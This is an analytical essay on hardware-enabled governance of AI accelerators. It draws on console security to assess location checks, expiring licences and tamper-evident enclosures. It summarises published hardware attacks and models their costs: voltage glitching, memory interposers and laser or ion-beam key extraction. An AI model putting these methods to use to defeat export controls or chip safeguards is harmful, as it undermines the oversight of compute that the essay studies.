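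The most ambitious proposal is flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, from *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024). An additional processor on the device would check what the accelerator computes against rules that decision-makers could rewrite without changing the hardware. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), from a month earlier, requires that there be no workable way to bypass the check, even with sophisticated tampering, without permanently disabling the device. Chen's team had only required that modifying the console cost more than buying ten games.

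### What Congress and Nvidia have done

Lawmakers from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to combat smuggling. The original Senate text, on the US Congress website, gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on the chips it covers. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders then agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package, and that the last lawmaker whose approval the bill needed agreed in early December. Congress had not yet passed the package, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

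The revised bill requires much less of the chip. The committee's definition of a "chip security mechanism", quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), includes periodic audits at the buyer's site. The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism and have a year to require it. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that an owner who can predict an inspection can move the evidence beforehand. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the options are inspections, written assurances from companies, and signals from the chip that reveal its location. The bill could therefore become law without adding new security hardware to accelerators.

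The industry has resisted even the bill's tracking requirements. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him the company could meet the requirements. Newsroom America reports that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia didn't respond to requests for confirmation.

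Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) reports that Nvidia objected publicly in August 2025, writing that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" because hackers could use them. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* cites the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption chip with built-in access for the US government. A researcher at AT&T found a serious flaw in it in 1994, and only one commercial phone ever used it.

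This objection is stronger against licences than against location checks. Somebody who stole a regulator's signing key, or found a bug in the code that reads licences, might be able to shut down data centres in several countries at once. A chip that only reports its location can leak information, but it can't stop anyone's work.

In 2025, Nvidia introduced optional software that helps data centres monitor the temperature, power use and faults of their GPUs, the graphics processors that do most AI computing. When announcing it, Nvidia repeated that its GPUs contain no tracking hardware. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the software, now called Fleet Intelligence, for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. These companies can use it to prove the identity and location of their GPUs to the agency that enforces export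 controls. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the software estimates location from server data and communication delays.

The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs. A single smuggled shipment can contain 10,000, according to Erich Grunewald, a researcher quoted in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. He describes smugglers who buy chips legally through a shell company in a country such as Malaysia, relabel them, send them to China and then close the company. Such a buyer may not be a neocloud and won't keep the software running.

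### A console approves programs, but an accelerator has to run any program

People at Microsoft examine an Xbox game and decide whether it is acceptable before Microsoft signs it. The console only has to check the signature, and doesn't need to analyze what the game does.

An AI accelerator can't be limited to programs its manufacturer has signed. Its owners are companies and laboratories that write new programs every day and change them between experiments. If the manufacturer had to sign each version, a laboratory would repeatedly have to wait for approval and show its most valuable trade secrets to a supplier that also serves its competitors. So the chip has to accept programs that nobody outside the laboratory has seen.

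This removes the main barrier that protected the Xbox. Attackers spent years trying to run their own code on the console, whereas the owner of an accelerator can run their own code on the first day, with full documentation and technical support. Secure boot can still guarantee that the chip's firmware is genuine, but it guarantees nothing about the owner's program, so the firmware has to enforce the rule while that program runs.

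Some rules are easier to enforce than others. The firmware can check whether a licence is valid, or which country the chip is in, without looking at the program the owner is running. Limits on quantity are also manageable. Microsoft's Developer Mode, for example, runs unapproved programs but caps the memory and graphics power they can use. The console can enforce those caps without analysing what the programs do.

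Rules about the purpose of a computation are much harder. Training a model, running a finished model and simulating the weather all consist largely of multiplying tables of numbers, and the chip performs the same instructions for each. A count of operations doesn't separate them either. Suppose a rule forbids unlicensed training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, and each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. A cluster of 10,000 chips would reach the limit in

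10²⁶ / (10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds

or about 289 days. Each chip would have done 10²² operations, exactly as many as a chip that spent those 289 days answering questions for a chatbot at the same speed. No limit on a single chip could stop the forbidden run without also stopping the chatbot.

Somebody has to combine information from many chips to tell training apart from running a chatbot. Training usually needs heavy traffic between thousands of chips, while a chatbot can answer a question with a few. RAND's fixed set is attractive because the hardware can restrict connections without interpreting the work. But the owner of an AI chip can rewrite a training program as often as necessary to adapt it to the restriction. Researchers have developed training methods that exchange data between distant groups of chips much less often, and these could reduce the traffic that the rule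 depends on. A game pirate doesn't have this option, because rewriting a copied game can't give it Microsoft's signature.

The flexHEG processor is meant to judge the computation itself. Its rules could cover the type of a computation as well as its size, and the *flex HEGs memo* calls for general-purpose computation to do this, with several kinds of input. This would be hard to secure because the processor would need access to the owner's programs and data, and would have to process whatever the owner chose to feed it. Microsoft had to isolate the part of the Xbox's boot ROM that reads data from the owner, even though that program was tiny. A processor that interprets AI workloads would be larger and would run all the time.

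A designer could also copy the Xbox's split between retail mode and Developer Mode. The chip would run any program alone or in a small group, but would enable its fastest connections to thousands of other chips only for software that a regulator had approved. Most owners would not need approval, but the largest laboratories would still have to wait for the regulator to sign their software.

### The Xbox's measures on today's accelerators

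The table mainly covers Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. Manufacturers publish little about some of these protections, so "unknown" doesn't mean that a chip lacks the protection.

| Xbox measure | Current accelerators | What it would protect | What differs in a data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate security processor | Yes | The rule-checking code and the keys | The owner's software sends it requests all day |
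| Per-device keys | Yes | The identity of each chip | A regulator can keep a list of chips |
| Changing key tree | Unknown | Secrets tied to one version of the firmware | Owners need little new encrypted data from the manufacturer |
| Anti-rollback | Apparently, on the H100 | New rules against old firmware | The server also runs firmware from other companies |
| Glitch defences | Extent unknown | The first code the chip runs | A chip may stay on for months after one success |
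| Encrypted memory | Partly | Models and data | Accelerators keep their fast memory inside the package |
| Attestation | Yes, on recent models | Reports of identity and firmware | It doesn't cover the owner's programs |

Nvidia's GPUs contain small embedded processors that run signed firmware, so they already have the most basic part of the Xbox design. But Nvidia's Linux drivers load tens of megabytes of firmware onto one of these processors, which manages the GPU and responds to the driver on the owner's computer. A mistake in any of that code might let the owner break in, as the unchecked requests between the Xbox's operating systems did. A licence check would be safer on its own processor, running a small program that answers only a few kinds of request.

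Giving each device its own key may be more useful for accelerators than for consoles. Nvidia describes certificates on each device that let the device sign statements about its firmware. Microsoft sold tens of millions of consoles to people it mostly didn't know, but data-centre GPUs cost tens of thousands of dollars each and usually go to companies in large orders. A regulator could therefore plausibly record who is responsible for each GPU.

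The changing key tree would probably help least. It protects the Xbox because owners want new games, but accelerator buyers get nothing comparable from the manufacturer after the sale. They supply their own programs and data, and the chip will keep working with its original firmware. A key tree could still tie a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, to approved firmware, which would matter to a company that rents out its model on other people's hardware. But to keep control over the chip's owner, the regulator needs something the owner must come back for, such as a licence that expires.

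Anti-rollback is also weaker on AI chips because they have no equivalent of new games. As on the Xbox, the counter only affects devices that install the update. An owner whose H100s have no licence check has a reason to refuse firmware that adds one, and wouldn't lose access to anything like Xbox Live by refusing. Firmware licensing is therefore much more promising for chips not yet sold than for those already in use.

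An AI server also contains firmware that the GPU's manufacturer didn't write. The main processor, network cards and remote-management controller often come from different companies, each with its own update system. Microsoft wrote the Xbox's boot code and specified its main chip, so it could choose to trust only that chip. An accelerator's designers would have to do the same by treating the rest of the server as hostile, including the host computer that sends the GPU its work. That rules out relying on the host to enforce the licence.

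### Glitches on a chip that rarely restarts

No publicly known study has tested a current AI accelerator against glitching as Gaasedelen tested the Xbox One, so its resistance is uncertain, as is that of the later Xbox models. The threat still applies to AI chips. Harrison and colleagues explain that cryptography protects exchanges between digital chips but not a chip's dependence on analog parts such as voltage regulators. They treat the supply voltage as another signal that an attacker with access to the board can manipulate, and suggest filtering the power supply inside the chip as one defence.

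Glitching is in one way more attractive in a data centre than on a console. Bliss has to succeed again every time the console starts, which makes it impractical for everyday play. An AI accelerator may run for months without a restart, so if a glitch disabled its licence check, half an hour of failed attempts would matter little compared with months of unrestricted work.

But AI chips in a data centre could also use a defence that would be unacceptable in a console, which is for the hardware to force a one-minute pause before each start. Nobody wants to wait that long for an Xbox, but the delay would matter little for a server that restarts a few times a year. With the pause, an attack that works once in 10,000 attempts would take about a week on average, and the millions of restarts that Gaasedelen needed to find the right settings would take years on a single chip. The pause has to come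 before the boot ROM runs, in circuits that the attacker can't also glitch. An attacker could search on many chips at once, though, so the pause would increase the cost of the search more than the time it takes.

An attack similar to Bliss has already worked on AMD's server chips. Buhren and colleagues at the Technical University of Berlin used a voltage glitch to run their own code on the security processor in three generations of these chips, and extracted keys that let them forge attestations (*One Glitch to Rule Them All*, 2021). The glitch exploited a fault in the execution of the boot ROM, which AMD couldn't fix in chips it had already sold. The attack came two years after Chen's lecture and more than four years before Bliss. AMD also made the Xbox One's chip, and although the attack doesn't prove that the two designs had the same weakness, it suggests that the Xbox One held out longer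 more because of Microsoft's additional defences, or weaker interest from attackers, than because of AMD's technology.

### Memory outside the package

Intel and AMD sell "confidential computing", which protects a customer's program and data from the company that runs the server. It encrypts them in DRAM, and attestation proves to the customer that the protection is on. In 2025 three groups attacked this encrypted memory by placing a device between the processor and its memory modules, much as Huang had imagined with Snoop-RAM in 2002. They published the attacks as *Battering RAM* (De Meulemeester et al., 2025), *WireTap* (Seto et al., 2025) and *TEE.fail* (Chuang et al., 2025).

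| Attack | Target | Equipment cost | Result | Manufacturers' reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD glitch, 2021 | AMD's server security processor | About $200 | Own code on the processor, and keys for forging attestations | AMD: attacks that need physical access are outside the design's aims |
| Battering RAM | Intel and AMD servers with DDR4 memory | $50 | Access to protected memory on Intel, and false attestation on AMD | Intel and AMD: the same |
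| WireTap | Intel servers with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | An attestation key | Intel: the same |
| TEE.fail | Intel and AMD servers with newer DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Secret keys, including attestation keys | Intel and AMD: the same; Nvidia pointed to physical security at the site |

None of these groups broke the cipher. WireTap and TEE.fail exploited repeating ciphertexts, as Wilke had done earlier. Battering RAM replayed old data, which worked because nothing checked that the data in memory was current. The earlier Intel circuit that Gueron described could detect such replays, but at first it protected only 128 megabytes. Intel gave up replay detection when it extended encryption to hundreds of gigabytes for servers. A smaller version of the same compromise probably explains why the Series X checks only certain regions of memory.

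The manufacturers' replies are reasonable for the product they were selling. A bank that rents a server mainly fears hackers and dishonest administrators, and it can choose a cloud company with good physical security. With a governed accelerator, the rules are meant to bind the company that physically controls the chip, so a design that doesn't defend against physical attacks by that company doesn't address the problem. In this respect the Xbox is a better precedent than a server, even though the server hardware is closer to an AI chip, because Chen assumed from the start that the owner would attach devices to the memory.

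An accelerator's memory is harder to reach. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacks of memory chips beside the processor, inside the same sealed package. Thousands of microscopic connections run between them, and there is no socket where an attacker could insert a device. Harrison and colleagues estimate that features on a circuit board are a hundred to a million times larger than those on a chip, which is why attacks on boards are so much cheaper. HBM shrinks the wires an attacker would want to tap from board scale towards chip scale. Nvidia's engineers relied on this difficulty of access when they left the H100's HBM unencrypted, though the chip's confidential mode encrypts data travelling between the GPU and the host.

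Encrypting the HBM as well would be hard, because an H100's memory moves about 3.35 terabytes per second, six times as much as the Series X's. Checking all of that memory for tampering would be even harder, because the table of hashes for 80 gigabytes would take up 625 megabytes, using the hash size assumed earlier for the Series X.

Most governance rules wouldn't need full memory protection. The owner already knows the program and data in the memory because they put them there. The owner mustn't read or change the licence, the counters or the keys, but these are small enough to keep on the processor's own silicon. Full memory protection becomes necessary if the chip holds another company's model, or if a flexHEG-style processor has to rely on the contents of its memory. A limit on clusters needs protection for the cables between chips, since an owner can tap or reroute them without opening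 a package. Nvidia's Blackwell generation can encrypt the connections between its GPUs, but this is meant to protect a customer's data, and encryption alone doesn't restrict which chips may connect.

TEE.fail also shows that if an accelerator's security evidence depends on the server around it, customers can trust the accelerator only as much as they trust that server. Without breaking Nvidia's hardware, Chuang and colleagues used keys stolen from the main processor to make a remote customer believe that an AI job was running in Nvidia's confidential mode when it had no such protection.

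### Attestation and the speed of light

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence brings attestation to ordinary data centres in much the same form as on the Xbox. A program on the host collects signed measurements of the GPU's firmware, and an Nvidia server checks them daily or whenever the customer wants.

The owner controls the host and can read the agent's source code, so a dishonest owner can stop the agent or change any data it sends other than the signed measurements, such as temperatures. The signed measurements are much harder to forge, but they exist only for the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Fleet Intelligence also supports the older Hopper generation but can't attest those chips, which include the H100s that Transformer describes vendors selling openly in Shenzhen. Even a perfect attestation proves only that the firmware is genuine, and a smuggler has no need to change the firmware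 unless it enforces a restriction.

For location, attestation needs a clock. In the method Grunewald describes, a trusted "landmark" server sends the chip a challenge, and the chip replies with proof of its identity. No signal travels faster than light, at about 300,000 kilometres per second, so if the reply arrives after t seconds, the chip's distance d from the server is at most

d = 300,000 × t / 2 kilometres

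Suppose a GPU is meant to be in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and a landmark server in Singapore gets its reply after 3 milliseconds. The GPU must be within 450 kilometres of the server. It can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. Slow networks and the time the chip needs to sign its answer can make it look farther away than it is, but not closer.

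The method is less useful near a border. Hanoi is under 200 kilometres from China, so a reply after 3 milliseconds wouldn't show which side of the border the chip was on. The server would have to be nearby and receive the reply in about 1 millisecond. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law argues that location checks would be unreliable and ineffective at scale. Transformer reports a successful demonstration on H100s, but one demonstration doesn't show how many chips in permitted locations would fail the check on busy networks around the world.

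Location checks work only if the key stays in the chip. If smugglers can extract it, a cheap computer in Johor can answer the checks correctly while the GPU runs in Shenzhen. The attacks on AMD's and Intel's attestation keys therefore matter here, although those keys belonged to server processors. A customer of confidential computing often accepts any genuine processor, so an attacker can deceive many customers with one stolen key. A regulator that expects a particular chip to answer from a particular place would be harder to deceive, because smugglers with 10,000 GPUs would need to extract 10,000 keys.

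Smugglers can also leave the location check unanswered. An Xbox that doesn't respond loses online play, but a GPU in an unauthorized data centre would compute as well as before. The authorities would learn from the missing reply that a chip may have gone astray, but by then the shell company that bought it may no longer exist. To penalize whoever has the chip for not responding, the location check would have to be tied to a licence, so that a GPU that stopped reporting would eventually stop working. To encourage manufacturers to develop such features, CNAS (2024) proposed in its December follow-up report that the government promise in advance not to apply new export restrictions to hardware that had them.

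## Would the protections survive attackers with far more to gain?

Chen's team could ignore laboratory attacks because nobody would spend thousands of dollars to avoid buying ten games. The owner of an accelerator has much more to gain. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) uses a 2023 price of $30,000 for an Nvidia H100, which is 50 times the $600 that a console owner might hope to save. Most console owners also have only one machine, whereas a single smuggled shipment can contain 10,000 accelerators, worth $300 million at that price.

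With that much at stake, a company can employ a full-time team, buy laboratory instruments and ruin dozens of chips in experiments. Gaasedelen presented his attack at a conference, so Microsoft knows what to fix in its next console. But a company or state that unlocked its accelerators would have no reason to tell anyone, and the manufacturer might repeat the mistake in the next generation. Twelve years without a public break would therefore be weaker evidence of security for an accelerator than for a console.

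### From companies to states

The design in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* is mainly meant to stop a secret project with about $1 billion, skilled hardware engineers and at least 10,000 chips to unlock. Stopping a state that openly attacks the chips it holds is a more ambitious goal. Such a state may have helped design or manufacture the chips, and may know of unpublished weaknesses in the cryptography.

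*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts attackers by ability. Companies that want to avoid licence fees or reporting would mostly look for software mistakes, such as a flaw in the licence check. Well-funded groups in countries that tolerate them could also use voltage glitches and side channels. States could open chips, probe them and edit their circuits.

Past attacks suggest that glitching needs fewer resources than Ansari assumes. Gaasedelen was new to glitching when he began work on the Xbox One. The equipment for the 2021 attack on AMD's server chips cost about $200, which any company with thousands of accelerators can afford.

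### What it costs to attack the silicon

The best public prices come from attacks on the RP2350, the microcontroller that Raspberry Pi offered a prize for breaking. The security company IOActive (2025) read its one-time programmable memory with a focused ion beam, an instrument that can image a chip and cut into it. The instrument costs several hundred thousand dollars to buy and tens of thousands a year to run, but a university laboratory may rent one out for around $200 an hour, or two to three times that with a trained operator. An attacker with this equipment could read the memory within days.

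The memory consists of antifuses, which manufacturers had promoted for years as much harder to read than flash. Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues showed in *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses* that this was untrue for a widely used design. Their result matters for AI chips because one version of the embedded off-switch would store its keys in antifuses.

In *Shoot on (Core)Sight*, Plin (2026) attacked a corrected version of the same microcontroller with a laser. A permanent setting disables the chip's debugging port, and the chip stores eight copies of the setting to protect it from faults. But a small register can override the setting while the chip is running. To locate this register, Plin photographed the faint infrared light that transistors give off when they switch, while software flipped different bits of the register. The differences between the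 pictures showed where to aim the laser. Each comparison took about 11 hours of exposures.

Plin then scanned about 0.006% of the chip's logic area with the laser and found two spots, less than 2 micrometres apart, where a pulse could turn debugging back on. A special reset stopped the start-up before the firmware had locked the secret, and Plin read out a 128-bit test key with the chip's glitch detectors set to their highest sensitivity. The laboratory set-up cost about $250,000, and Plin had to cut away part of the packaging to expose the back of the silicon.

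Much of that work was a search, which belongs to the research cost, R. Someone who knew where the two spots were could skip most of the search on the next chip, although Plin tested only one chip and didn't show how closely the positions match on others. The equipment is also getting cheaper. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) reports that laser systems of this general kind now cost less than €1,000 to build, including the home-made one that broke an earlier version of the RP2350.

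Accelerators should be harder to attack this way because their circuits are much smaller. According to *Embedded Off-Switches*, features made with processes below 7 nanometres are too small for the most common ion-beam tools to edit. None of these works estimates the cost of reading a key from a current accelerator, so any estimate has to use the prices for the microcontroller and is probably too low.

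### One chip, a thousand and ten thousand

The attack costs R/N + c per chip, as it did for the console. Suppose the research costs $10 million, enough for about ten specialists and their equipment for three years. Suppose also that an unlocked chip is worth $30,000 to the attacker and a locked one nothing, and that if one method works on every chip, applying it costs $1,000 per chip in parts and labour.

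If each chip has its own key, the attacker also needs 24 hours of ion-beam time per chip, which adds $12,000 at $500 an hour with an operator. If reading the key ruins the chip, the attacker loses another $30,000. The research cost, the labour cost and the 24 hours are assumptions.

| Chips (N) | One method for all chips | One method, ten times the research | A key to extract from each chip | A key to extract, and the chip is lost |
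|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,001,000 | $100,001,000 | $10,013,000 | $10,043,000 |
| 1,000 | $11,000 | $101,000 | $23,000 | $53,000 |
| 10,000 | $2,000 | $11,000 | $14,000 | $44,000 |

The attack pays when it costs less than $30,000 per chip, which is never the case for an attacker with only one chip. Making the research ten times as expensive would deter an owner of 1,000 chips, but not an owner of 10,000. For an owner of 100,000, it would add only $900 per chip. Separate keys add $12,000 per chip regardless of how many chips the attacker has, so they matter more than delay as that number grows.

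But giving each accelerator its own key stops the attack only if extracting a key costs more than the chip is worth, as in the last column. An extra $12,000 would rule out any attack on a console, yet it is less than half the value of an H100. So it matters a lot whether the chip survives the extraction. IOActive's method requires stripping material from the chip, which would normally leave an attacker with a key but no working chip to use it with. Plin's chip, however, still worked after its preparation.

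Ansari argues that even states couldn't probe or edit thousands of chips individually, because such attacks "do not scale". That isn't obvious if each attack takes as much time and money as it did on the microcontroller. At a day per key, extracting 10,000 keys would take 28 instruments running day and night for a year. At $500,000 each, the instruments would cost $14 million, less than 5% of the chips' $300 million value. Finding enough trained operators might be harder than buying the instruments. Ansari's claim becomes much more plausible if extraction destroys the chip or takes weeks.

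A designer can also put many secrets in one chip. If each of 1,000 security blocks held a different key, and each key took another 24 hours to read, unlocking a single chip would cost $12 million. The main design in *Embedded Off-Switches* stores no secrets in the chip. Its blocks contain only a public key for checking licences, so an attacker who read the chip still couldn't forge a licence and would have to disable the blocks instead. Ansari doubts that the proposed 40,000 transistors per block leave enough room for glitch detectors and protection against side channels.

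Delay is more useful when each chip has its own key. Suppose a chip loses its value evenly over five years, and attackers need three years to find a method. The chip then has $12,000 of value left. If one method works on every chip, the attack is still profitable for anyone with more than about 900 of them. If attackers have to spend $13,000 on each chip, they lose money no matter how many they have.

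AI systems could shorten the research. Gaasedelen used them to write emulators for the attack he presented in March 2026, and *CRESS* (Hepp, Ludwig and colleagues, 2026) includes deep learning among the methods for tracing a chip's wiring in microscope images. The think tank IFP expects AI models to increasingly help attackers with fewer resources, but none of this evidence measures how much money AI would save them. If R fell from $10 million to $1 million, the break-even point for a shared method would fall from about 345 chips to 35. The cost of preparing and probing each chip would probably change much less, which is another reason to make attackers repeat that work for every chip.

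### Known buyers and inspectors

A regulator's list of accelerator buyers makes it harder for a modchip seller to spread the research cost over thousands of customers, because most potential customers would have contracts and reputations to lose. The list offers no protection against a single owner of 10,000 chips, who can spread the cost over their own chips.

A list of buyers does allow inspectors to check whether the chips are still there and whether anyone has altered them. They wouldn't have to examine every chip. If an owner had altered 1,000 out of 10,000, a random sample of 30 would include at least one altered chip with a probability of

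1 − 0.9³⁰ = 96%

If the owner had altered only 100, the inspectors would need a sample of about 300 for roughly the same chance. These figures assume that inspectors recognize every altered chip they examine. Harrison and colleagues found that researchers know little about how subtle tampering can be, or how well normal variation between circuit boards could hide it. Inspectors usually also need a trusted board for comparison.

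A voltage glitch may leave no trace in the chip. Before an inspector visits, the owner can put back any capacitors removed for the attack and take off the added wires. The inspector would then need a reliable record of what the chip had been doing, but a successful glitch might have let the owner falsify that record.

The owner can also refuse to let inspectors in. A refusal is suspicious, and a regulator can respond by stopping further sales or withholding licences. But a smuggler's shell company may have disappeared by then, and a state that already has all the chips it needs may not care.

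### Enclosures that record an intrusion

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* distinguishes three degrees of protection. Hardware is tamper-proof if no relevant attacker has the ability and money to tamper with it, tamper-resistant if tampering costs too much for some of them, and tamper-evident if an inspector can quickly and cheaply notice an attack after it happens. The same enclosure could therefore be tamper-proof against a small company but only tamper-resistant when states are among the attackers.

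Ansari thinks governance needs only tamper evidence when the attacker is a state, much as international nuclear inspectors rely on seals and records that show interference. When the attacker is a company or non-state group, the hardware has to make cheating more expensive than complying. This is a lower standard than the one in the *flex HEGs memo*.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a design that combines the flexHEG processor with a secure enclosure to protect the hardware from tampering. In a related design that Ansari describes, sensors would detect an intrusion, erase the chip's secrets and possibly blow fuses that permanently disable it. An attacker who triggered the sensors would move to the last column of the cost table, because each failed attempt would ruin a chip.

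Harrison and colleagues note that sensors that are always on can protect a device "on the attacker's desk", while periodic inspections can't. But such sensors might mistake a repair or a cooling fault for an attack, and destroying a $30,000 chip by mistake would be expensive. The enclosure could record the event instead of destroying the chip, but the record would be useless if the owner never let anyone read it.

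According to Ansari, the enclosure's proponents accept that early versions "may need to compromise on security". IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* also supports the idea, and warns that monitoring can be undermined in many cheap ways on chips without such protection. Most of today's accelerators lack it.

### Licences that run out

*Embedded Off-Switches* proposes chips that need new licences to keep working, because no regulator can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown, shielded room. Each security block on the chip generates a random number, and the owner takes it to the regulator, which signs a licence for that number only, so the owner can't use the same licence twice. The block checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance. Every operation reduces the allowance by one, and at zero the block stops the part of the chip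 it controls.

Owners can therefore keep their chips offline, but they still need new licences. They can carry the numbers and licences in and out on a memory stick, which helps honest owners who do secret work or have a broken network connection. An owner who stops requesting licences runs out of allowance, possibly within days. The allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip is switched on, so any increase caused by a glitch would last only until the chip next lost power.

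Licences also help make remote checks enforceable, because a regulator can make each renewal depend on passing one. Repeating the check helps against an attack that wears off, such as a glitch, but not against an attacker who has extracted the chip's key.

To guard against theft of the key that signs the licences, *Embedded Off-Switches* suggests requiring several independent parties to sign together and giving each batch of chips a different key. A thief with one batch's key could unlock only that batch.

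Many countries would object to the licence because it would let a foreign government shut down their data centres. Ansari considers remote disablement technically feasible after more research, but politically speculative for this reason. Proposals to require the consent of several governments exist only in outline. A country that depended on imported chips might prefer slower chips without a licence, which would give other manufacturers a reason to supply such chips.

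### Five years instead of twelve

An accelerator may not have to resist attack for as long as the 2013 Xbox One did. *Embedded Off-Switches* assumes five years of use in several of its calculations. A manufacturer can also fix flaws in the boot ROM with each new generation, and the old chips become less valuable to attackers and regulators over time.

Even in five years, a well-funded team of ten full-time specialists could put in 50 person-years of work, about 25 times as much as Gaasedelen put into Bliss. Ten people rarely work ten times as fast as one on a problem like this, but the difference is large enough that the Xbox's twelve years offer little reassurance. Fixing known flaws doesn't guarantee safety either, since Plin found a new way into the RP2350 after Raspberry Pi had fixed four of the earlier ones.

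The service life can even be part of the protection. One version of the security block uses no cryptography, only 10,000 secret bits that the regulator also knows. Each licence reveals 50 of them, so after roughly 100 licences over five years, the owner might know half. To forge the next licence, the owner would have to guess about 25 unknown bits, which takes up to

2²⁵ = 33.6 million attempts

At one attempt per second, that would take about a year. But if the owner kept the chip for ten years and received licences at the same rate, the regulator could have revealed all 10,000 bits, and the owner could write licences without guessing. A chip designed this way would be unsafe long before it was as old as the Xbox One was when it was hacked.

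Owners don't have to replace their chips on schedule. A laboratory that can buy newer accelerators will want them for their speed, but one under export controls may keep its old chips running for as long as possible. Replacing them all for security would also be expensive. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* puts the cost of replacing 4 million H100s at $120 billion. New protections would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough chips, according to an estimate Ansari cites.

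### How researchers grade security against states

The most widely used scale comes from RAND's report *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, on preventing the theft of AI models. According to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a company whose head co-wrote the report, it identifies 38 ways to steal a model and defines five security levels. *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, describes Level 1 as protection against amateurs, Level 3 as protection against criminal syndicates or insiders, and Level 5 as protection against a state that has made the organization a priority target.

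The attackers at the top of RAND's scale have the equivalent of about 1,000 experts and up to $1 billion for a single operation, the same budget as the secret project in *Embedded Off-Switches*. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt to turn Level 5 into detailed requirements, adds that these attackers' expertise is years ahead of anything public. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* uses a similar five-step scale for research secrets, which are harder to protect because an employee can reveal some of them in a short conversation.

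These levels don't apply directly to a governed accelerator, because RAND assumes that the data centre's operator wants to keep attackers out, and so counts guards, locked rooms and background checks as part of the defence. With a governed accelerator, the operator may be the attacker, and the guards might keep inspectors out. A data centre could reach Level 5 against foreign spies and still not protect its chips from its own managers.

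Hepp and colleagues developed a scale that fits hardware better. They rate an attack partly by who could carry it out, from a hobbyist through ordinary and specialized laboratories to an attacker with unlimited resources, such as a state. They also record whether the attacker is a customer, a designer or the factory, and how much access to the supply chain the attack requires. The final score runs from 0 to 10. Its weights come from interviews with experts, so it reflects their judgement rather than measured costs.

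Recording the attacker's place in the supply chain matters because a state might not need to open thousands of chips. Ansari considers a back door added during design, manufacture or packaging a more serious danger, because every chip in the production run would contain it. Separate keys would then make the attack no harder. *Embedded Off-Switches* suggests checking the final design and taking apart a random sample of finished chips. That could reveal an added circuit, but it could be hard to find among an accelerator's tens of billions of transistors.

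### Can on-chip enforcement hold?

*Embedded Off-Switches* makes the most optimistic argument. In most computer security, an attacker needs only one success, but with thousands of security blocks on a chip, the attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the surrounding circuits. This argument depends on the blocks failing separately and on nobody finding a path through the chip that avoids them all.

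*Verifying International Agreements on AI* disagrees. It predicts that on-chip mechanisms will have flaws that nobody can repair unless governments and manufacturers make a major effort, which might include replacing millions of chips. One reason is that manufacturers have a commercial incentive to compromise on security when the same chip has to run AI programs and police them, because better security may delay the product, make it slower or require a different supplier.

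The two positions are closer than they seem, because *Verifying International Agreements on AI* is most pessimistic about complex mechanisms and changing rules. An off-switch only has to check a signature and count, which leaves far less room for mistakes than judging whether a training run is permitted. A simple licence could therefore hold up reasonably well on a chip where a more ambitious rule failed.

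*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests putting the verification hardware outside the AI chip, so that each can be designed for its own job. Engineers could then improve the verification hardware without redesigning the chip. But somebody has to install it at the owner's site and keep it connected. States that had agreed to inspect each other's data centres could arrange that, but external hardware wouldn't help control smuggled chips in a building that no inspector knows about.
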